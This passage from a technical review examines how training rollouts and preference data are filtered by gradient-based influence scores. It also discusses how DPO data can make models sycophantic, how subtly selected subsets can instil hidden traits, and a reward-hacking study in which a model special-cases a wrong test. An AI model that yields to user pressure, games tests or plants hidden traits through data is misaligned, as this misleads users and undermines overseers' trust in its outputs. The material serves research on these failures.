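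In LunarLander, Liu and colleagues found two samples that looked harmful in the short term but helped over several rounds. In both, the policy steadied the spacecraft. Scores limited to one round also tended to be too high for samples from late in an episode.

To check the scores, Liu and colleagues removed samples, trained again with new rollouts and compared the actual effects with the predicted ones. On Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated walking robots, they removed random groups of 4,096 samples, while on FrozenLake they measured the effect of removing single samples. The table shows the correlations:

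| Score | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

The sampling effect made no difference on the robot tasks. It may matter more on FrozenLake, where the learning rate was 50 times higher, but the results there varied a lot between runs. Liu and colleagues prove that the sampling effect stays small relative to the optimisation effect under certain conditions, including a learning rate that falls over time. Even the better scores are only a rough guide on the robot tasks, because a correlation of 0.2 is weak. The earlier study *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* found a strong correlation, but it kept the later rollouts fixed, which left the sampling effect out of the test as well.

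### RINSE

Liu and colleagues use these scores in a filter called RINSE. It trains normally for up to five rounds, stopping early if the average return falls. It then scores all the samples from those rounds, using new rollouts from the latest policy as the reference and ignoring the sampling effect. After dropping the samples with the most negative scores, it restores the policy from before those rounds and trains again on the remaining samples. A single backward pass through the saved updates gives all the scores, so RINSE does not have to trace each sample separately.

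The second round of training uses rollouts that a different policy generated. A penalty limits how far the policy drifts during this replay, but the mismatch grows with the length of the window. In tests with windows of up to ten rounds, the benefit levelled off at about four or five rounds.

The table shows how many rollouts and how much time each filter needed to reach the performance of ordinary PPO, which counts as 100:

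| Task | Rollouts, IIF | Rollouts, RINSE | Time, IIF | Time, RINSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86 | 75 | 110 | 103 |
| HalfCheetah | 58 | 45 | 75 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 53 | 50 | 76 | 90 |
| BipedalWalker | 75 | 47 | 95 | 68 |
| Hopper | 72 | 64 | 95 | 89 |
| FrozenLake | 64 | 54 | 133 | 116 |

RINSE needed the fewest rollouts on every task. Its time savings are less consistent because scoring and retraining add 62 to 128 percent to the time for each round. It was slower than IIF on LunarLander and than ordinary PPO on Ant and FrozenLake. IIF was also slower than PPO on FrozenLake in these tests, whereas Hu and colleagues measured a time saving of 31 percent, so speed-ups depend heavily on the implementation. Collecting rollouts takes little time in these simulations, and a filter that reduces the number of rollouts would be more useful where each one takes long to generate or score.

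Liu and colleagues repeated the detoxification task with the language model GPT-Neo. In running time, RINSE lowered toxicity more than three times as fast as ordinary PPO and more than twice as fast as IIF. At the same level of toxicity, its text was more varied and more predictable to a separate language model, so RINSE had not lowered toxicity just by making the text repetitive or garbled.

The comparison with IIF overstates RINSE's advantage. Both filters used a discard ratio of only 10 percent, whereas Hu and colleagues had dropped about half of all responses, and much of their speed-up came from the shorter rounds. At the lower ratio, IIF learned only slightly faster than ordinary PPO. A fairer test would use the best ratio for each filter.

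Detoxification is also an easy case for both filters. The responses are 30 tokens long, a classifier can judge them fairly well, and GPT-Neo is far smaller than current models. Longer answers mix good and bad steps, and judgments of helpfulness or tact are less reliable.

### When the reward itself is wrong

IIF, DTV and RINSE derive their targets from the reward that trains the policy, so they can remove a rollout whose advantage misrepresents that reward but cannot detect that the reward favours the wrong behaviour. If a reward model scores flattery too highly, a candid response that earns a high score for its clear explanation opposes the average update, and the filter may drop it. Dropping it strengthens the bias, much as dropping high-loss labels does in a biased preference dataset.

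The detoxification tests would not reveal this problem, because the reward and the tests measured nearly the same thing. To catch it, the filter needs a target that does not come from the training reward. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026), for example, uses human-preferred answers to score reasoning rollouts.

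## Filtering rollouts against a chosen set of examples

Developers can also choose a reference set themselves and drop the rollouts whose updates work against it. This lets them filter for one objective, such as harmlessness, even when most of the batch concerns something else.

Suppose a model has one parameter for skill at mathematics and one for caution with dangerous requests, and most of the batch consists of mathematics problems. The average gradient is (0.8, 0.2) for the batch and (0, 1) for a reference set of dangerous requests. A good mathematics answer with the gradient (1, −0.2) scores 0.76 against the batch but −0.2 against the reference set. A careful refusal with the gradient (−0.3, 0.5) scores −0.14 against the batch and 0.5 against the reference set. A filter that drops samples with negative scores therefore removes the refusal if it uses the batch average, as DTV does, and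 the mathematics answer if it uses the reference set.

Including answers that people wrote or approved in the reference set can add information that the reward model lacks. If the set contains only prompts, the reward model still has to score the policy's responses.

### Eight prompts as the target

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-based Online Experience Selection for Effective RLHF*, use prompts alone. Their method, InfOES, represents harmlessness or helpfulness by eight prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Each round has five steps:

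1. The policy answers the eight reference prompts, always choosing the most likely next token, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. InfOES computes the average gradient of Â log π(y | x) over these answers, where Â is the estimated advantage of answer y to prompt x.
3. The policy answers a batch of ordinary training prompts.
4. InfOES scores each of these rollouts by the dot product of its gradient with the reference gradient, as TracIn does.
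5. It drops the rollouts with the lowest scores, and the training algorithm updates the policy on the rest.

The paper uses τ for two different cutoffs. In the written algorithm, τ is a score that a rollout must exceed to be kept. In the experiments, τ is the share of rollouts to drop, so τ = 0.15 means that InfOES drops the lowest-scoring 15 percent in every round, however many of them are harmful.

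### Training on the worst quarter

To test the scores, Gong and colleagues trained policies with PPO on only a quarter of the rollouts at a time. The table gives the reward that each policy then earned on test prompts:

| Rollouts used | TinyLlama-1.1B | Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before RLHF) | −3.08 | −2.21 |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | −4.49 | −2.53 |
| Random quarter | −2.04 | −1.29 |
| Highest-scoring quarter | −1.76 | −0.82 |

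Training on the lowest-scoring quarter of rollouts left both models worse than no training, which is strong evidence that these rollouts, taken together, hurt performance on the target. The scores were better at identifying bad rollouts than good ones. For TinyLlama, the lowest quarter ended 2.45 points below the random quarter, while the highest quarter ended only 0.28 above it. This favours using the scores to drop the lowest-scoring rollouts over using them to pick a few of the highest-scoring ones.

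The test exaggerates the harm that these rollouts do in ordinary training, where the other three quarters counteract them. Rewards in the full training runs also reached about 2 to 5 points, so the quarter runs probably cover only an early stage of learning.

### Gains in full training runs

In the main experiments, Gong and colleagues added InfOES to PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE++, another algorithm without a value function. They trained on prompts from HH-RLHF, from PKU-SafeRLHF and from a mixture of 50,000 prompts that also covered casual conversation, mathematics and programming. The table averages the results for harmlessness and helpfulness over the three sets of prompts. "Steps saved" shows how much sooner InfOES reached the best result of ordinary training:

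| Model and algorithm | Test reward, all rollouts | Test reward, InfOES | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B, PPO | 3.04 | 3.21 | 21.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, GRPO | 2.90 | 3.05 | 19.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, REINFORCE++ | 2.88 | 3.01 | 21.8% |
| Alpaca-7B, PPO | 3.65 | 3.83 | 18.9% |
| Alpaca-7B, GRPO | 3.45 | 3.53 | 18.5% |
| Alpaca-7B, REINFORCE++ | 3.46 | 3.62 | 22.2% |

InfOES did better in 34 of the 36 comparisons behind these averages. Many of the gains were only about 0.1, and Gong and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs, but chance would rarely produce such a consistent pattern. The largest gains came on the mixture, where many prompts have little to do with the target. For example, TinyLlama's harmlessness reward on the mixture rose from 2.41 to 2.92 with PPO.

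InfOES reduces training time by less than it reduces the number of steps, because the policy has to generate every response before InfOES can score it, and the scoring lengthens each round by about 8 percent. When Gong and colleagues trained TinyLlama with PPO on the mixture, InfOES cut total training time by 11 percent, from 414 to 367 minutes.

As InfOES dropped a larger share of rollouts, performance first rose and then declined. Dropping rollouts at random or selecting them by length never beat training on all of them, so smaller batches do not explain the improvement from InfOES. Learnability, a rule that prefers prompts whose answers earn varied rewards, also never beat training on all rollouts.

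### Which rollouts score low

Gong and colleagues describe two common kinds of low-scoring rollout when the target is harmlessness. One kind has an irrelevant task. In their example, the policy is prompted to put the solutions of an equation in a box marked "Your Answer", but it just copies those words into the box. The rollout received a reward of −1.26 and an influence score of −0.46.

The other kind has a relevant prompt but a wrong reward. In one example, a user asked how to humiliate someone with a joke, and the policy recommended kindness and respect. The reward model gave this answer a reward of −1.02, so training would discourage it, and its influence score was −0.53. By contrast, an answer listing car parts worth stealing had a reward of −4.375 and an influence score of +0.50, because discouraging it serves the target.

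The mathematics example shows a drawback of using a narrow reference set. The policy's answer was worthless and earned a low reward, so the rollout could have taught the policy to stop copying placeholders. InfOES classifies it as harmful only because the update would interfere with harmlessness. Gong and colleagues do not report how a policy trained on rollouts filtered for harmlessness performs on mathematics or helpfulness, though they acknowledge that some rollouts help one objective and hurt another.

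InfOES can detect a wrong reward like the one in the joke example when the reward model is inconsistent, even though the same model scores the reference answers. If the model usually rewards respectful answers to the eight reference prompts, the gradient from a rollout where it penalises a respectful answer will oppose the reference gradient. But if it penalises respectful answers throughout, the reference gradient has the same bias and the wrong rewards look helpful.

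### Testing without the reward model

In these experiments, the same reward model is used to train the policy, score the reference answers and measure the final result. It is also weak. On RewardBench, it scored the better answer higher in 72 percent of safety comparisons and in only 46 percent of the harder chat comparisons, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. A higher test reward could therefore mean that the policy has become better at exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

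An independent test would help rule this out. The paper mentions a human evaluation, but its appendix reports only judgments by GPT-4. For each set of training prompts, GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts from the test data and 100 from S-Eval, a safety test with prompts written by a language model. The table shows wins and losses for InfOES against learnability, which had the highest reward among the other selection methods; the remaining comparisons were ties.

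| Training prompts | TinyLlama, test data | TinyLlama, S-Eval | Alpaca, test data | Alpaca, S-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 39–14 | 25–16 | 36–15 | 22–17 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 36–14 | 20–18 | 32–15 | 21–14 |
| Mixture | 58–22 | 48–20 | 65–14 | 45–22 |

These results support InfOES on the test data, and on S-Eval when training used the mixture. The other differences on S-Eval are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 compared InfOES only with other ways of selecting rollouts, not with ordinary training on all of them, so the claim that filtering beats ordinary RLHF depends on the reward model's scores alone.

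A small mathematics experiment does use a separate measure. The reference set was eight examples, and an automatic answer checker supplied the rewards. InfOES raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K from 75.6 to 77.0 percent and cut training time by 8 percent. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so an accuracy gain of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Comparing rollouts with worked solutions

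I-PPO, which Shu and colleagues published in April 2026, uses a reference set of problems with worked solutions that represent the reasoning people prefer. It applies to reasoning rather than to training on human preferences, since the policy is rewarded for a correct final answer.

I-PPO first computes the gradient of the ordinary next-word loss on these solutions. It then takes the dot product with the gradient of each rollout's PPO loss. Leaving out the loss terms for the value function and for variety, a rollout's score at the start of an update is

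A (d_rollout · d_ref),

where A is its advantage, d_rollout is the parameter direction that makes the rollout more likely, and d_ref is the direction that makes the worked solutions more likely. A rewarded rollout scores below zero if making it more likely would make the worked solutions less likely. A penalised rollout scores below zero if it resembles them, for example because it contains nine good steps and one slip. I-PPO drops both.

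It then weights each remaining rollout by its score divided by the average score of those it kept. If three rollouts remain with scores of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03, the average is 0.04 and their weights are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75. Performance fell when Shu and colleagues removed this weighting, and also when they dropped half of the rollouts at random.

They tested I-PPO on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For LLaMA-3-8B, the average share of correct answers among eight attempts was:

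| Training | GSM8K (mathematics) | OlympiadBench (physics) | ECQA (everyday behaviour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.0% | 10.6% | 68.6% |
| GRPO | 51.1% | 15.2% | 70.1% |
| PPO | 55.7% | 16.1% | 71.1% |
| I-PPO | 68.3% | 21.6% | 78.2% |

The chance that at least one of the eight attempts was right rose less, from 87.6 percent with PPO to 90.4 percent with I-PPO on GSM8K. I-PPO thus mostly made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes. Shu and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement in 36 of 45 settings, which covered five models, three datasets and three measures. They calculated the margins of error by running each trained model five times, so the margins do not include differences between training runs.

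I-PPO also had more information than PPO. Its reference set was a dataset's whole validation split or, if there was none, a tenth of the training data (about 750 worked solutions for GSM8K). Shu and colleagues did not test whether PPO would have matched I-PPO if it had also trained on those solutions.

Scoring takes about 0.12 seconds per rollout, or a minute for a batch of 512, which makes early rounds slower than ordinary PPO. Later rounds are faster because more rollouts have negative scores, and total training time was shorter than with PPO. On GSM8K, negative scores outnumbered positive ones after about 200 training steps. Training stops when no rollout has a positive score. This rule is based on progress toward the reference solutions, so training could end while the policy still had other things to learn.

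Shu and colleagues chose PPO because GRPO calculates each answer's advantage relative to the others in its group. If one of four answers is correct and the filter removes it before that calculation, the other three have equal rewards, so their advantages are zero and they provide no training signal. InfOES still improved GRPO on average, so filtering can help there, but the dependence on the group makes a single rollout's score harder to interpret.

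### Flawed reasoning behind correct answers

Rewarding a correct final answer also reinforces bad reasoning that happens to produce it. In one rollout, the policy worked out that a drink cost −2 dollars and then gave the correct answer, 2. I-PPO gave this rollout a negative score and dropped it.

To find out how common such cases were, Shu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasoning in rollouts with correct answers. The table shows the results for mathematics with their smallest and largest models:

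| Reasoning behind a correct answer | Rho-1B, dropped | Rho-1B, kept | LLaMA-3-8B, dropped | LLaMA-3-8B, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 9.1% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Nonsensical | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Skipped steps | 30.4% | 18.8% | 27.3% | 11.4% |
| None of these | 58.8% | 77.6% | 70.5% | 87.8% |

Flawed reasoning was about twice as common among the dropped rollouts as among the kept ones. But most of it was skipped steps, which are not necessarily mistakes. In one dropped rollout, the model noted that a shop has 14 cats and three dogs for every two cats, then went straight to the correct answer of 21 dogs. About 70 percent of the correct LLaMA answers that I-PPO dropped had none of the three flaws.

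The rates for wrong steps are also uncertain. When people checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications, they disagreed with 7, and in several of those GPT-4o had found fault with sound reasoning. This 7 percent error rate is larger than the share of LLaMA rollouts with wrong steps.

I-PPO's scores probably depend partly on style. Shu and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were common in high-scoring rollouts. Several corresponded to explicit step-by-step arithmetic, and one to putting the final answer on a separate line in a fixed format. If the reference set contains only fully written-out solutions, I-PPO may therefore score a short or unusual solution as harmful even if it is right.

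I-PPO is easier to adapt to a new subject than a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps and needs its own training. I-PPO only needs new worked solutions. PPO with a process reward model for mathematics did about as well as I-PPO on some datasets but failed on physics and everyday behaviour.

### Size, noise and bias

Gong and colleagues also tested different reference sets for TinyLlama's harmlessness on the mixture of prompts:

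| Reference set | Test reward |
|---|---|
| None (all rollouts kept) | 2.41 |
| 8 hand-picked prompts | 2.92 |
| 8 random harmlessness prompts, two draws | 2.90 and 2.87 |
| 16 prompts | 2.97 |
| 32 prompts | 3.01 |
| 8 prompts, 1 replaced by a random prompt from the mixture | 2.83 |
| 8 prompts, 2 replaced | 2.60 |
| 8 prompts, 4 replaced | 2.36 |

Averaging explains why so few prompts can be enough. Suppose each prompt's gradient is the sum of a shared direction of length 1 and unrelated noise of length s. With n prompts, the cosine similarity between the average gradient and the shared direction is about

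1 / √(1 + s²/n).

If s is 2, the similarity is 0.45 for one prompt, 0.82 for eight and 0.94 for 32. Under this formula, adding prompts cannot remove a bias they all share, because the bias becomes part of the shared direction. For example, a harmlessness set that contains only dangerous requests may favour refusal in general, which would make a useful answer to a harmless question about bleach look harmful.

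*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that small reference sets also work for choosing whole problems. The method compares each problem's gradient with that of a trusted set and trains on the problems whose gradients are most similar. The target was an arithmetic game called Countdown. Accuracy was 32.7 percent with 10 reference problems, 32.1 percent with 30 and 34.0 percent with 100, compared with 10.4 percent for random selection. Countdown games made up 12 percent of the available problems but 93 percent of those selected at the start.

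A trusted set can also help identify unreliable rewards. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the rewards for half of the problems with coin flips. These problems made up 17.8 percent of the first selection made with the trusted set and 29.9 percent by step 100. Selecting problems that the policy solved about half the time gave a much worse result, with 82 percent of the selection corrupted, because coin flips make a problem's success rate look like 50 percent.

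Training directly on the reference problems raised accuracy on those problems but not on other tests, so a small reference set is more useful for filtering than as training data. Yang and colleagues warn that a mismatched set would steer selection toward the wrong problems. However, they got a modest benefit from a partial match, using problems from one mathematics competition to guide training for a later year's contest and for a harder competition.

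### When the reference set barely changes the ranking

Changing the reference set often has little effect on which samples the filter drops, because the gradients have so much in common that the ranking stays almost the same. Suppose two reference sets have gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1), two samples have gradients (5, 2) and (3, −2), and each score is a dot product. The samples score 52 and 28 with the first set and 48 and 32 with the second, so the first sample ranks higher both times. Without the large first component, they score 2 and −2 with the first set and −2 and 2 with the second, so the ranking reverses.

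In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning examples, where 50 directions accounted for 87 to 89 percent of the variation between gradients. None of the four existing methods that used a reference set did better on average than picking the longest examples. Removing the dominant directions and taking the size of each gradient into account gave an average score of 60.7 on mathematics tests, compared with 58.7 for the longest examples and 55.0 for random ones.

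The scores also depend on what the model learned before scoring. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the reference set fixed and changed only the data for a short warm-up run. The resulting lists of the 500 best examples overlapped by 7 to 67 percent.

Training on examples that closely match the reference set may still not produce a better model. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) chose instruction-tuning examples whose gradients were closest to those of a reference set. This reliably lowered the loss on that set but improved performance on the actual task less consistently. With larger training sets, randomly chosen examples often did just as well.

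All three studies selected the best examples for supervised fine-tuning, which is harder than dropping the worst 15 percent of rollouts. The reference set did affect InfOES, since replacing four of its eight prompts erased the gain. Developers can check their own filter by scoring one batch against two reference sets and counting how many rollouts it drops both times.

### No reference set, or several

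A reference set is not always necessary. Jia and colleagues compared DTV, which uses only the batch's average gradient, with GradAlign on GSM8K. DTV reached 54.8 percent accuracy and GradAlign 48.8 percent. When they reversed the order of the rewards in 20 percent of groups, DTV reached 54.1 percent and GradAlign 47.8 percent. DTV drops single rollouts while GradAlign selects whole problems, which may explain some of the gap. The test also suited DTV, because most rewards were still right and all the problems belonged to the target subject. A trusted reference set is more useful when most of the batch is outside the target subject or the reward is consistently biased.

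Developers with several objectives can use a reference set for each. Gong and colleagues suggest adding the scores with a weight for each objective, but did not test this. A rollout that scores −0.2 for harmlessness and 0.5 for mathematics would total 0.3 with both weights set to 1 and stay in training. If one set has much larger gradients than the others, however, its scores dominate the sum.

*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) avoids this by ranking training prompts separately against each set and combining the ranks. Ranks put all the sets on the same scale, but they don't show which samples are harmful, because the lowest-ranked sample in a batch may still have a positive score. A filter that uses combined ranks should therefore also check the original scores before dropping anything.

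## When removing samples does not remove the behaviour

Filtering works best when a few samples cause most of the harm. Suppose that 100,000 preference pairs raise a model's rate of flattery by 20 percentage points. If 1,000 of those pairs cause the whole increase, deleting them eliminates it. If every pair contributes equally, deleting any 1,000 lowers the increase by only 0.2 points.

### Sycophancy from pairs that look harmless

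Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, investigated why Ai2's OLMo 3 7B became more sycophantic during DPO. They asked it 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly. A simulated user then objected, for example by telling the model it was wrong and should try again. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over 11 objections. It was 12.5 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 31.6 percent after DPO and 33.0 percent after the final stage of training.

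None of these objections suggested another answer. When the user did suggest a specific wrong option, the model already gave in about 97 percent of the time before DPO, and did so about as often afterwards. DPO therefore made the model more sensitive to vague pressure. The choice of test may also explain why Bhalla and colleagues, who trained a different model on the same preference data, saw little change in general sycophancy scores.

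The preference data, Dolci, contains almost nothing that resembles the test. Only 4 percent of its pairs have more than one turn of conversation. Blank and colleagues found 11 pairs in which the user corrects a fact, and the chosen response never abandoned a correct answer in these pairs.

They also checked whether the labels reward agreement more generally, which is how Shapira and colleagues explain sycophancy, and found that the labels favoured accuracy over agreement. A language model judged whether each response endorsed a belief expressed by the user. When only one of the two responses endorsed the belief, that response was the chosen one 10.6 percent of the time if the belief was false and 87.3 percent of the time if it was true.

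### The models that wrote the responses

About half of Dolci comes from delta learning, in which a strong model, Qwen3-32B, writes every chosen response and a weak one, Qwen3-0.6B, writes every rejected response, so nobody has to compare them. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from a pool of 23 models. DPO on the delta-learning pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 38.1 percent in the paper's full results (35 in its main text), compared with 21.1 percent for the pairs GPT-4.1 judged.

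The DPO formula suggests why the choice of writers matters. Let p_C(y) be the probability that the chosen model writes response y, and p_R(y) the probability that the rejected model does. If all the chosen responses come from one model and all the rejected ones from the other, the reward that best explains the labels is

r(y) = log[p_C(y) / p_R(y)],

apart from a constant. This reward is high for anything that the chosen model does more often than the rejected one, whether or not it makes a response better. Qwen3-32B gave in to 13.6 percent of objections and Qwen3-0.6B to 0.6 percent. The implied reward for giving in is therefore about log(13.6/0.6), or 3.1. Because the reward depends on the ratio, the trained model can become more sycophantic than either of the models that wrote its data, as happened here.

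To test this explanation, Blank and colleagues had different pairs of models write new responses to the same prompts, and trained 15 versions of OLMo 3. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76 percent of the variation in the results (R² = 0.76). The table shows six of the versions:

| Chosen / rejected model | Chosen model's rate | Rejected model's rate | Trained model's rate |
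|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B / Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B / Qwen3-32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B / OLMo-2-32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B / OLMo-2-7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B / Qwen3-4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-14B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 6.6% |

The OLMo 2 results support the explanation well. The larger OLMo 2 model is less sycophantic, and using it for the chosen responses made the trained model less sycophantic. The last two rows show the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, yet choosing its responses nearly doubled the trained model's sycophancy rate, which started at 12.5 percent. Some other difference between large and small models must also contribute.

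Swapping the labels of the original pair cut the sycophancy rate to 0.6 percent, which is strong evidence that the contrast between the writers causes the sycophancy. The swap is not a usable fix, because the model then learned to write like the weak writer. Its accuracy on MMLU, the source of the questions, was 39.3 percent, compared with 57.7 percent with the original labels. About a fifth of its answers contained no readable choice.

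The effect also occurs with training methods other than DPO and models other than OLMo. Six other methods that contrast good responses with bad ones gave rates between 32 and 45 percent, while supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone gave 21.3 percent. For Tülu 3 8B, whose official preference data came from a judge choosing among responses from many models, DPO lowered the rate from 11.4 to 7.0 percent. When Blank and colleagues replaced that data with delta-learning pairs, the rate rose to 27.0 percent.

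### Removing 60,000 pairs

Blank and colleagues then tried to filter out the sycophancy with Xiao and Aranguri's probe method. Removing 30,000 pairs with this method had greatly reduced harmful compliance in OLMo 2, but removing as many as 60,000 pairs, nearly a quarter of the dataset, had little effect on the sycophancy.

One failed filter does not prove that there was nothing to find, since the probe may simply have ranked the pairs badly. Blank and colleagues therefore also trained on random subsets of the delta-learning pairs:

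| Delta-learning pairs used | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| All (about 125,000) | 38.1% |

As the amount of data increased, sycophancy grew at about the same pace as the model's ability to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. Blank and colleagues point out that 75,000 pairs are enough to match the official DPO model's sycophancy, so a developer could discard over 70 percent of Dolci without making the model less sycophantic. This holds only if the remaining pairs all come from delta learning.

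The gradual rise would also appear if a small minority of pairs caused the behaviour, because a random half of the data contains about half of any minority. The case for a diffuse cause is stronger because targeted removal also failed, and because changing the writers but not the prompts changed the result.

### How weak signals add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer an explanation of how pairs can teach a behaviour that none of them displays. Their method, logit-linear selection, starts with an instruction s that describes a behaviour, such as always answering in Spanish. It then measures how much this instruction increases a model's preference for the chosen response y_c over the rejected response y_r:

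w = [log p(y_c | x, s) − log p(y_r | x, s)] − [log p(y_c | x) − log p(y_r | x)].

Suppose the two responses have log-probabilities of −40 and −42 without the instruction, and −41 and −44 with it. The gap grows from 2 to 3, so w is 1. Neither response needs to contain any Spanish. The method selects the pairs with the highest scores and trains a model on them without the instruction.

Syla and Li (2026), in *Lecture 20*, notes on a lecture by one of the paper's co-authors, give the reasoning behind the method. It assumes that the log-probability of a response is approximately the dot product of two vectors, one for the instruction and one for the prompt and response:

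log p(y | x, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(x, y).

Under this assumption, w measures how far a pair points in the direction of the instruction:

w ≈ [φ(s) − φ(none)] · [ψ(x, y_c) − ψ(x, y_r)].

Training moves the model roughly in the direction of the sum of the pushes from all pairs, so many weak pushes can have a large total effect. If the pushes toward a behaviour average 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1, only about 52 percent of pairs push toward it, and reading them one by one would reveal little. Over 25,000 pairs, however, the pushes add up to 1,250, while chance typically shifts the total by only about 158.

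Aden-Ali and colleagues removed examples directly related to the target behaviour from ordinary preference datasets, then used this method to select subsets of the remaining data. Models trained on the subsets preferred a particular animal, answered in a language that did not appear in the data or took on an evil persona. The same subsets also produced these behaviours in models from different families than the one used to select them.

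Blank and colleagues applied the method to sycophancy, using an instruction to yield to social pressure and change any disputed answer. They chose it from 12 candidates because it raised OLMo's sycophancy rate by 16 percentage points. An instruction describing the model as extremely sycophantic raised the rate by only 0.8 points. An auditor who picks an obvious description of a trait may therefore score the data against the wrong direction.

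One experiment compared training on the 25,000 highest-scoring delta-learning pairs with training on 25,000 random ones. Under Aden-Ali and colleagues' training settings, the selected pairs increased sycophancy by less than 3 percentage points more than the random pairs did, and under OLMo 3's settings they increased it no more than the random pairs. Removing the selected pairs from the dataset did not reduce sycophancy. On Tulu 2.5, which combines several older preference datasets, the selected pairs did produce a more sycophantic model than random pairs.

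Blank and colleagues attribute the difference to delta learning. If every pair contrasts the same two models, a random subset already points toward sycophancy, and selection has little to add. The table works through an invented example with bell-shaped variation, where a positive push makes the model more sycophantic:

| | Pairs from many sources | Pairs from one strong and one weak model |
|---|---|---|
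| Average push | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Average in the highest-scoring fifth | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Average after removing that fifth | −0.11 | 0.28 |

Selecting pairs from the mixed dataset creates a push toward the behaviour that the full dataset lacks, and removing those same pairs reverses the push. In the delta-learning dataset, removing the selected pairs barely reduces the push.

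Because the signal is spread across many pairs, an audit can examine the dataset as a whole instead of one pair at a time. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, which searches for a written instruction that captures what a dataset teaches. SALVE recovered prompts that reflected hidden traits, including sycophancy and misalignment, from preference datasets built with logit-linear selection. But the data had been deliberately selected to concentrate those traits, so the result does not show that SALVE would find an accidental trait in data like Dolci.

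### Filters that did no better than chance

Filtering has also failed on supervised fine-tuning data. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee describe a small-scale version of OLMo 3's fine-tuning that used 25,000 examples. They looked at seven behaviours that were more common after this training, including using bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid and refusing harmful requests.

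In one study, researchers ranked the training examples for each behaviour in four ways: with influence functions, with probes trained on the model's activations, by comparing activations before and after training, and with a language model judge. They then removed the top 10 or 25 percent, retrained the model, and compared the result with removing the same number at random. For most behaviours, none of the methods worked better than random removal. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10 percent of the data did not make the model use such wording less often.

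The methods themselves were capable of finding bad data. As a test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. The advice made the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Each method then removed 6,000 examples:

| Method | Share of the risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
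| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation comparison | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

This was a much easier problem, because half of the data was bad and a reader could tell which half.

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations for the failure on ordinary data. The behaviours may come from weak signals throughout the dataset, as with sycophancy in Dolci. Or the model may have learned them before fine-tuning, as part of how an assistant talks, and almost any fine-tuning data may bring them out. They favour the second explanation because training on programming problems alone produced most of the behaviours, and starting the earlier model's reasoning with "Okay," was enough to make it act more like the fine-tuned one. If they are right, filtering the fine-tuning data cannot remove the behaviours, because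 the model had already learned them.

Refusal was the exception. Training on programming problems did not increase it, filtering reduced it, and adding back the examples ranked highest for refusal restored it.

Some commenters questioned the results. Rosser and Lee found that deleting the bold markers from the training data did not reduce bold formatting in the model's answers. One commenter reported a quick replication in which deleting them from the right examples did reduce it. In that replication, the model already used bold in 69 percent of its answers before fine-tuning, rather than 29 percent, though the commenter cautioned that subtle errors could explain the differences. Others noted that OLMo 3's earlier training already includes data much like the fine-tuning set. Rosser and Lee had repeated some tests from a checkpoint that predates this data for that reason, and filtering worked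 somewhat better there. Their evaluations had only 100 questions per behaviour, so they could have missed small effects.

### Correct answers with suspect reasoning

Removing every bad answer can leave bad reasoning in the data. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 study by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test. The model could pass that test only by writing a special case for it instead of solving the problem properly, which is a form of reward hacking. When told to pass the tests by any means, the model wrote such a special case 28 percent of the time.

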